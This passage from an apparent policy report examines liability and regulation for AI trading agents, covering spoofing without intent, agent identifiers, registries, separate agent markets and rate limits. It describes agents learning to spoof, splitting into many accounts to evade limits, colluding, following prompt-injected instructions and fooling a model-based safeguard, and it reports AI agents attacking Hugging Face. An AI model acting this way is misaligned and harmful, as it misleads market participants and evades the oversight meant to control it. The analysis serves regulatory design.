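Honest traders need this protection because a market maker who cancels in response to a price move can leave the same records as a spoofer who planned to cancel from the start. In the Toronto data discussed earlier, the most active traders traded only about 3% of the volume they posted.

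When a person wrote the trading program, investigators can look for intent in the instructions that person received. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first trader convicted under the futures law's ban on spoofing. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software whose large orders would act as decoys. If an agent discovers the same tactic by trial and error, investigators have no such instructions to find. The agent's written reasoning is weak evidence, because it may not match how the agent reached its decision. Even if a court accepted that software can have intent, the court could not fine or imprison the software.

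Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, find the same difficulty in two broader CFTC rules. Rule 180.1 bans intentional or reckless fraud and manipulation, and Rule 180.2 bans manipulating prices directly, but both require somebody to have had a particular state of mind. In a December 2024 letter, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing duties apply to AI, but did not explain how to establish intent when software made the decision.

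The problem has already arisen outside finance, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace scienter if something similar happened in the securities markets with no person behind it.

### Four substitutes for intent

The main alternatives are recklessness, failure to supervise, strict liability and rules based on a trade's effects. They give different results depending on what the people involved knew.

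| Basis of liability | The customer asked for decoy orders | The customer ignored a warning | Nobody had any warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Customer liable | Hard to prove | Nobody liable |
| Recklessness | Customer liable | Customer probably liable | Nobody liable |
| Failure to supervise | Broker liable if it missed clear signs | Broker liable if it let the orders continue | Probably nobody liable |
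| Strict liability | Whoever the law names | Whoever the law names | Whoever the law names |
| Effect on the market | Customer liable | Customer liable | Customer probably liable |

**Recklessness** means ignoring an obvious danger. Adopting this standard would change the law least, since recklessness is already enough for liability under Rule 180.1. It could also reach a developer that sold a trading agent after its own tests had shown the agent spoofing. But the CFTC said in its 2013 guidance that spoofing requires more than recklessness, so the standard would not fit the rule that most closely describes the trade. It also favours people who pay less attention, because a customer who reads the agent's log and does nothing is easier to blame than one who never opens it.

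A firm can be penalised for **failure to supervise** even if nobody intended the trades. The SEC penalised Knight Capital for poor controls after it bought $3.5 billion of shares by mistake. A broker can see an agent's every order and disconnect it, even when the customer is not watching. However, the securities law on failure to supervise applies when another "person" under the firm's supervision has broken the law. An outside agent is not a person, and if nobody had the required intent, there may be no violation. The Market Access Rule does not have this problem because it applies directly to the broker's controls. Even so, a broker with reasonable controls would not be liable for a trade that nobody could have foreseen. A stricter duty might lead brokers to refuse outside agents and offer only their own.

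**Strict liability** makes somebody pay for harm even if they were careful. It suits harms that are small in each case but large in total. If agents from one developer made the trade above once a week for each of 10,000 customers, buyers would overpay by $26 million a year, but each customer would gain only $2,600. Regulators would struggle to pursue 10,000 people, whereas the developer could correct the model for all of them. But the developer does not control what customers ask for or what their agents read, and might block trading to avoid claims. Making the customer liable would be simpler, but customers cannot inspect the model.

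US futures law makes a principal responsible for the acts of an "official, agent, or other person" within the scope of their job. Congress wrote those words long before software could trade on its own, so it is doubtful that they cover an AI agent. Ordinary product liability law is also little help, because most US states do not allow such claims for purely financial losses.

**Rules based on effects** depend on what an order did to the market. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The person responsible can defend it by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. A regulator can therefore start from the order records without first establishing intent, but honest traders may have to justify their cancellations. Market makers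 still operate in the EU, so firms with compliance staff can evidently manage this. Retail customers would find it harder, since they may not know why their agent cancelled an order.

### What US officials have done

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sent 13 questions about trading agents to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They asked whether a broker's duties shrink when a customer uses an outside agent, what liability developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register. They also asked whether the SEC had formally approved any of these services before they launched, and whether it had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would trade alike. Another question was about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. If such instructions caused the trade above, the person who wrote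 them would be an obvious target for prosecution, but only if investigators could find that person.

The letter also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology. It would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put their own interests ahead of investors'. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July, but it is unclear whether the SEC has replied.

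The CFTC, which regulates futures and claims authority over prediction markets, has been more active. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in a March 2026 speech published by Mondo Visione that the agency must not "smother innovators" with rules designed for a different era. He has since indicated that the agency may write new rules for higher-risk uses of AI such as trading and financial advice, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The CFTC was already meeting firms that wanted to build AI models into advisory software and exchanges.

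On 28 October the CFTC held a public forum with a session on agents that trade for other people. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig used the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on the cryptocurrency ether and spends them on groceries. He asked whether the developer should register, who is responsible for the agent's actions, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. Present rules assume that the CFTC can identify each participant and its role.

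Selig also said that agents might give small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that large institutions have. But he warned that agents could make unexpected choices as markets shift, that agents built on similar models might trade alike, and that their speed could make surveillance harder. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he asked the industry for ideas. The agenda contained questions for discussion but no proposed rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

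On 3 December the CFTC proposed protections for retail participants, including those in prediction markets. The main measures cover marketing, incentive programmes and the safeguarding of property, according to AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026). None of these is specific to AI agents.

One part of the CFTC's proposal could still affect AI agents. It would require clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers to guarantee payment, to accept some participants directly instead of through a broker. If those participants used agents, no broker would monitor the orders or disconnect an agent that misbehaved, so the exchange and the clearing house would have to do more of that work. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, so the CFTC could still address this.

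### Other jurisdictions

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not normally apply to trading agents. The Act's list of high-risk uses in finance includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. A broker's system that also decided which customers could borrow might fall under the item on credit. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as keeping technical documentation, but these do not make them responsible for a customer's trades. The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, will make software makers strictly liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data, but not for trading losses.

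Financial firms have clearer duties. ESMA said in 2024 that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. A company that uses an agent to manage clients' portfolios at its own discretion would normally need a licence, even if the AI Act does not treat the agent as high-risk.

The UK has kept the EU's effects-based definition of manipulation. Its regulator, the FCA, plans no separate rules for AI and relies on existing ones, including a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business. If a bank's own agent manipulated a price, the FCA would know which executive to question, but there is no equivalent person when a retail customer uses their own agent.

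India assigns responsibility most directly. Since February 2025, firms that its regulator SEBI supervises have been solely responsible for the output of any AI they use, even if another company built it. Brokers are also responsible for outside algorithms they offer to customers. India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that SEBI need not prove intent when it acts against fraudulent or unfair trading. SEBI would thus have two advantages over the SEC in a case like the one above. It could hold a firm responsible, at least when the agent came through a broker, and it would not have to prove intent.

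The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, can make recommendations but cannot impose rules. Its 2021 guidance recommends that regulators require firms to name senior managers responsible for AI, test and monitor their systems, and oversee outside suppliers. In a March 2025 report, IOSCO noted that some regulators apply existing rules to AI while others are writing new ones. The 2021 guidance covers brokers and asset managers, so, like FINRA's, it leaves a gap when customers supply the agent.

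### Is existing law enough?

One argument that existing law suffices is that it is already broad. Bans on fraud apply to everyone, brokers have to check every order, and the definitions of broker and adviser do not depend on the technology a company uses. The SEC has also brought cases over algorithms without an AI law. Debevoise recounts that it charged the investment firm BlueCrest with failing to tell clients that an algorithm managed much of their money and performed worse than the firm's human traders. A law written for AI agents would need to define them, and software can easily stay just outside a definition, as racing's limit of six bets a second shows.

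This argument is convincing for an agent that a broker or adviser runs, because a regulated firm chose the agent, can test it and must answer for its recommendations. It is less convincing when customers bring their own agents. The broker disclaims responsibility for the agent's decisions, the developer may not have to register, and the customer, who accepts the risk by contract, usually knows the least about how the model works.

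A case against a developer would also be difficult under present law. In 2019 US prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had written custom software for a trader who used it to spoof. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. A civil regulator would have less to prove, but the developer of a general-purpose model has a much weaker connection to any particular trade than Thakkar had.

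A LexBlog article predicts that disputes over responsibility will resemble those over crypto, where years of litigation left it unclear whether developers were liable for what people did with their software. Courts might reach sensible answers about agents, but only in cases that somebody has the money and evidence to bring. A buyer who overpaid by five cents a share is unlikely to sue, or even to know that anything went wrong.

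## Which rules have been proposed for AI agents, and how do they compare with the evidence?

Most proposed rules would let a market identify who is behind an agent's order. Few would change how the market sets prices, although the clearest reductions in trading costs have come from changes to trading speed and design. There is no evidence yet that identification alone reduces people's losses, but many other rules are easy to avoid without it.

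### Putting a name on an order

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link each action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described what such an ID might contain. It would refer to one instance of a system, roughly one user's session with a model. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID could link to a description of the model, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance created or that created it.

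Suppose an agent wants to buy 500 Yes contracts at 60 cents on a prediction market, for $300. It sends its ID with the order, and the exchange verifies the ID by checking a digital signature. The exchange can look up past incidents before it accepts the order. Chan and colleagues would still accept an order without an ID, but they suggest limiting how many such orders the sender can place. They think IDs are most justified for large transactions, so a $300 order might not need one.

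Brokers can already identify customers by their accounts and by API keys, the codes that software uses to log in, but these don't show whether an agent at one broker is also trading through another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere. Two exchanges would need a global identifier to discover that they are watching the same agent, and India's algorithm identifiers, which each exchange issues, seem to be local.

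Some weaknesses of agent IDs are hard to fix. A user can lend an ID to someone else, or copy one agent's instructions into a new session by hand so that the two don't appear linked. People who run a model on their own computer have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

An ID is more useful to an investigator if it leads to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and compare it to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there was good reason, so other traders would not have to see it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar registry. An exchange's computer could confirm that an identified person or company was behind the 500-contract order, but the registry would not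 disclose who it was.

Registration could also settle an ambiguity in existing law. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) notes that trading rules refer to decisions by "persons" or "firms", so it is unclear how they apply when an agent acts without approval. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider making a registered person legally accountable for everything an agent does. They point out that the law rarely holds people responsible for events they could neither foresee nor control. The law also usually limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority, which an instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves very vague.

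Their alternative is to make the agent itself a legal person that others could sue. It would need its own assets for a court to seize. If the agent in the example held $1,000 and its trades cost other people $50,000, most of them would get nothing unless the law required the agent to hold more or carry insurance.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) addresses agents that split into copies or work in swarms, which makes them hard to count. It proposes a new legal entity, the A-corp, that would connect agents to humans and give them something to lose. The agents would then have a reason to organise themselves into units that the law can recognise, so officials would not have to work out which agents share a goal. This theory about how agents respond to incentives is untested. In trading, agents could profit from appearing to be many separate accounts, which would give them a reason not to organise this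 way.

Registration also has to account for agents that change after they are registered. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of the agent's architecture and weights, the numbers it learned in training. Any change to either would suspend the agent's certification until a new audit. This would stop an operator from getting one model approved and then switching to another. But an agent that retrains every night would need an audit every day, and one that learns by keeping notes could change its behaviour without changing its fingerprint.

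Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents might need something like an occupational licence to work in finance, with special training and testing. Such an approval can mislead people if nobody checks it properly. Chan and colleagues cite a study of websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that vouched for their privacy practices. The certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

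### A market of their own

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose keeping some of the agents' trading separate from everyone else's. They call a market in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", and they use "permeability" to mean how much events inside it can affect the outside. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident and would prefer to design the boundary deliberately. One reason is that rapid trading between machines can spill over into the human economy, as they say it did in the flash crash of 2010.

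Giving agents their own currency is one way to make the boundary less permeable. The $300 would first pass through a controlled exchange point. The agent would then buy its 500 contracts from another agent, and its owner would have to convert any winnings back into dollars to collect them. If a thousand agents rushed to buy and pushed the price from 60 to 90 cents, people in the ordinary market would not have to trade at that price.

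The boundary between the markets would be hard to maintain if both offered contracts on the same event. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents in the agents' market and 70 cents in the people's market, where No costs 30. Anyone with access to both could buy Yes from the agents and No from the people, paying 90 cents for a guaranteed $1. These trades would bring the two prices together, but some of the profit would come from people who had overpaid for Yes. A barrier strict enough to prevent such trades would also keep the agents' information out of the people's price. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless.

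They also propose three layers of oversight. Software would monitor every trade, a second automated system could temporarily freeze suspicious accounts, and people would review only the most difficult cases. A freeze could stop a manipulator within moments. But a market maker frozen by mistake would lose money if its offers stayed in the market after news made them outdated, so the system would also have to cancel those offers.

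Chan and colleagues suggest a milder separation, in which agents and people use the same market through separate channels. Strict rate limits on the human channel would give agents a reason to use their own. During an incident, the operator could close the agents' channel and let people continue. In US racing, syndicates already connect in a similar way, through special platforms that vet them and mark their bets. Those platforms also pay rebates, which shows that a separate channel can become a way to sell better terms.

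### Proving that an order is within its limits

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a scheme specifically for securities. Before an agent's order could reach the market, software called Lean would have to verify a mathematical proof that the order satisfies fixed limits on capital and price. For example, if an agent with a $25,000 limit had already committed $24,800, a $300 order would bring the total to $25,100. No valid proof would exist, so the order would not reach the market.

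Proofs are mainly an improvement over using a second language model as the safeguard, since a cleverly worded request might get that model to approve a bad order. An ordinary program can check a single limit just as well by comparing two numbers, but proofs are more useful when many rules interact. Either method checks only the rules that somebody has written down, so it would still allow latency arbitrage. It must also cover every route to the exchange, which Knight Capital's limit did not.

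Gong suggests that regulators could instead require a person to approve high-impact decisions. That would probably exempt a $300 order, even if a thousand agents each placed one.

### When to look to racing and when to look to securities

Neither history is a complete guide to a new market. Four questions help to decide which one applies.

| | Racing pool | Stock exchange | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|
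| Is one side's gain the other's loss? | Yes, after the operator takes its cut | Yes over minutes, but investors can all gain over years | Yes, before fees |
| Do people know their price when they commit? | No | Yes, if they accept an offer or set a limit | Yes, if they accept an offer or set a limit |
| Does the venue profit from the machines? | Yes, through host fees and sometimes by owning their betting platform | Yes, through trading fees and sales of fast data | Usually, if it charges fees or needs them to post offers |
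| Can people trade elsewhere? | Only in other pools or, where legal, at fixed odds | Usually, and wholesalers fill most US retail orders | Sometimes, if another platform lists the same event |

When one side's gain is the other's loss, as in prediction markets and betting on races, a narrower spread is not enough to show that people are better off. The regulator should also measure what each group wins and loses. Trading against a better-informed seller is less of a risk for someone who buys a share and holds it for 20 years, because the company's profits can outweigh a poor purchase price.

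The second question determines which trading rules make sense. A cut-off in race betting gives people time to see the syndicates' bets before choosing their own. On a stock exchange or prediction market, later trades cannot change the price a buyer has already paid, so the evidence from securities markets on spreads and outdated offers is more relevant.

A venue that profits from machines may be slow to restrict them, as racing's rebates and the exchanges' volume discounts suggest. Competition can limit this reluctance if dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. But the machines' operators can leave too, and a venue that restricts machines on its own may lose their business without protecting people elsewhere.

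### Eight instruments compared

| Instrument | Harm addressed | Result in racing | Result in securities | Cost | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Hidden manipulation and split accounts | Tracks can follow each syndicate, but publish little | Regulators can trace orders and measure who loses; no proven effect on losses | Administration and loss of privacy | Borrow an identity or trade as a person |
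| Order-rate limits | Bulk betting in the last seconds | New York's index of late changes in exacta odds fell 56% | No clear test of a limit; India's threshold is too new | May stop market makers from updating offers | Use more accounts or fewer, larger orders |
| Earlier cut-offs | Late odds changes | Syndicates almost left Santa Anita's win pool, but some late changes remained | No close equivalent | Lost fees and possibly less accurate odds | Bet through a retail account |
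| Higher fees | The machines' price advantage | In Hong Kong, professionals bet 8% less and the operator earned 2% more from them | Canada's message fee widened spreads and raised retail losses | May drive away useful traders | Move to a cheaper venue |
| Equal terms | Unfair access | Kentucky's bill died, so there is no result | Costs fell when more US firms could buy fast data, but races continued elsewhere | Loss of large customers | Negotiate a discount that only one trader can earn |
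| Human-only venues | Losses to machines | Less late money in New York's protected pool; no figures on winnings | No direct test; separating retail orders can widen exchange spreads | Fewer offers and less accurate prices | Have a person enter the agent's orders |
| Batch auctions | Races to outdated offers | Pools pay one price but still reward late betting | Adverse selection rose 36% when Taiwan abandoned auctions | Market makers must wait to resell | Trade on a continuous exchange |
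| Kill switches | Malfunctions | No published test | Required in the EU, but their effect is hard to measure | May cancel useful offers | Restart under another account |

Results from one market may not carry over to another, even when the fees look alike. Hong Kong's higher fee fell on professionals who were betting against the public. Canada's fell mostly on firms that posted offers for the public to accept, so people there paid part of the cost. Before copying either fee, a regulator would need to know which kind of trader would pay it.

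The racing results are also better evidence of how syndicates behave than of how other people fare. The securities studies measure costs more directly, though many cover professional firms that trade far faster than an AI agent built on a language model.

### Twenty accounts that stay below the limit

US tracks treat a customer as a computer-assisted player only above six bets a second. Suppose an operator wants to bet on all 720 possible trifectas in a ten-horse race just before betting closes. At five bets a second, one account would take 144 seconds. If the operator divided the combinations among twenty accounts, each betting at that same rate, they would together place 100 bets a second and finish in 7.2 seconds.

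The threshold fails because it applies to each account separately, while the odds depend on everyone's bets together. An operator can always bet faster by adding another account, without any account breaking the rule. Agents make this easier because one agent can copy itself and coordinate the copies without hiring anyone.

If all twenty accounts carried the same owner's identity, the track could add up their bets. It could then classify the group as one computer-assisted player or make the accounts share a limit of six bets a second. Under the shared limit, they could place only 43 bets in 7.2 seconds instead of 720.

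Shared identification would help with other rules too. If one account posts a spoofing order and another makes the sale that profits from it, neither account's records look very suspicious alone, but together they do. A kill switch would work better if it stopped all twenty accounts, since stopping only one could let the other nineteen continue.

Chan and colleagues describe the general problem as a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities. Their example is a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming music through fake accounts. Tomašev and colleagues propose proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different person. This could stop someone from opening twenty accounts under invented names, but not from paying nineteen friends to open accounts for them.

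A market would need different information in each case.

| Who is behind the twenty accounts? | Does the owner's identity connect them? | Does a link to a parent agent connect them? | Does the model's name connect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator using real details | Yes | Yes, if one agent created the others | Yes, but it also matches unrelated customers |
| One operator using friends' names | No | Yes, unless the operator started each agent separately | Yes, with the same problem |
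| Twenty customers of one product | No | Probably not | Yes |

Twenty independent customers who use the same AI product should not have to share a betting limit meant for one owner. But if a fault in that product makes all their agents bet wildly, the venue needs the model's name to stop them together, and an identifier that records only the owner would not provide it.

A rate limit would not suit every kind of bet, even with perfect identification. An operator can put $10,000 on one horse with a single order, and a limit on orders per second does not restrict the size of the bet or the quality of the forecast behind it.

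### A prediction market with many agents

Suppose a prediction market charges a fee of 1% of stakes, and agents supply 40% of the money. If agents get back $1.02 after fees for each dollar they stake, people lose 3% of their stakes, according to the formula for racing pools. If agents supplied 80% of the money and kept the same return, people would lose 13%, because the agents' larger total profit would come from a smaller pool of people's money.

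Agents are unlikely to keep the same profit margin when they mostly trade with each other. If competition reduced their return to exactly $1 on the dollar, people would lose 5%. If agents with 40% of the money got back only 95 cents on the dollar, people would make a profit of about 1.7%. Most agents have lost money in published tests, so the presence of many agents does not by itself show that people are losing to them.

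Reliable labels on agents' accounts would help to settle this, because researchers could compare people's results before and after agents arrived. The labels would not have to reveal anyone's name to the public.

An earlier cut-off would achieve little in a market on next year's election, because a person who buys Yes at 60 cents keeps that price whatever agents do later. It could matter more in a five-minute bitcoin market, where someone with faster data may almost know the result in the final seconds. Closing the market earlier would reduce that advantage. The price would then miss the latest information, but few people need an accurate forecast of an event seconds away.

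Batch auctions would protect people who leave offers standing, as in the earlier share example, because agents reacting to the same news would have to outbid one another. This protection is stronger when many agents compete.

Auctions offer less protection to a person who accepts a bad price from someone who knows more. In the Polymarket bitcoin study, traders who accepted offers were already losing, and a fee for accepting offers, or a delay that let market makers cancel first, would burden them further. That study was small, so an operator should check who loses in its own markets before choosing whom to charge.

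Order-rate limits would slow programs that search thousands of contracts for inconsistent prices. They would hardly affect an agent that reads the news and makes one well-informed trade a day. The limits could also stop market makers from updating their offers quickly, which would make them widen their spreads. Higher fees would have a similar effect if they applied to every message.

A human-only market would be difficult to police, because a person can ask an agent what to buy and then enter the order by hand. Proof of personhood would show that a human owned the account, but not whether the human or an agent had chosen the trade. Manual entry would still prevent agents from placing thousands of orders a second, so a human-only market could protect people from strategies that depend on speed.

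Equal terms would at least let customers see what others pay. A platform that gave large market makers a discount, for example, could offer the same rate to anyone who kept offers of the same size open for the same length of time. Few individuals could meet those conditions without software, but many could if agents became cheap and reliable.

A kill switch would need the most care in a market that depends on agents. If a fault affected one popular model, the operator could block every agent that used it. But if those agents had posted 80% of the offers, blocking them could leave people with nobody to trade with. Pausing the whole market might then be safer than closing only the agents' channel.

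### Do rules for agents protect bad prices and large firms?

Informed agents make money by correcting prices, so a rule that keeps them out may leave people's mistakes uncorrected. This can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. In Green and colleagues' model of race betting, for example, people who bet on longshots lost less because informed bettors took part.

Special rules could also protect established firms from competition. If registration and audits cost $20,000 a year, a firm with $100 million would pay 0.02% of its capital, while someone with a $10,000 account would pay twice its value. Chan and colleagues recognise that ID requirements could shut out people who run their own models or force them to use a commercial deployer. If the rules applied only to AI agents, high-frequency firms with fixed algorithms would be exempt. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion weakened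 as more informed traders joined, so keeping small agents out could help the remaining traders collude by holding back their trades.

These are good arguments against bans and expensive licences. They are weaker against requiring identification, because an identified agent can still correct a price. Evidence from Taiwan's auctions also suggests that some restrictions on fast trading do not make prices much less accurate. An auction lets agents use their information but makes them compete on price instead of speed.

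Identification can also be inexpensive. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated security certificates for websites, as a possible model for people who run their own agents. A market could give everyone a basic ID and audit only owners who trade large amounts across all their accounts. It could apply the same test to fixed algorithms, so that a firm could not avoid an audit just by not calling its software an "agent".

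A cheap registry could still favour established firms if they controlled it. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies should license and regulate agents. In racing, the companies that own tracks also own syndicate platforms and hold most of the betting records, which is a reason for caution about private control. If exchanges or AI developers ran the registry, they could delay a competitor's registration or keep useful data to themselves, so outsiders would need a way to appeal and researchers would need access to the records.
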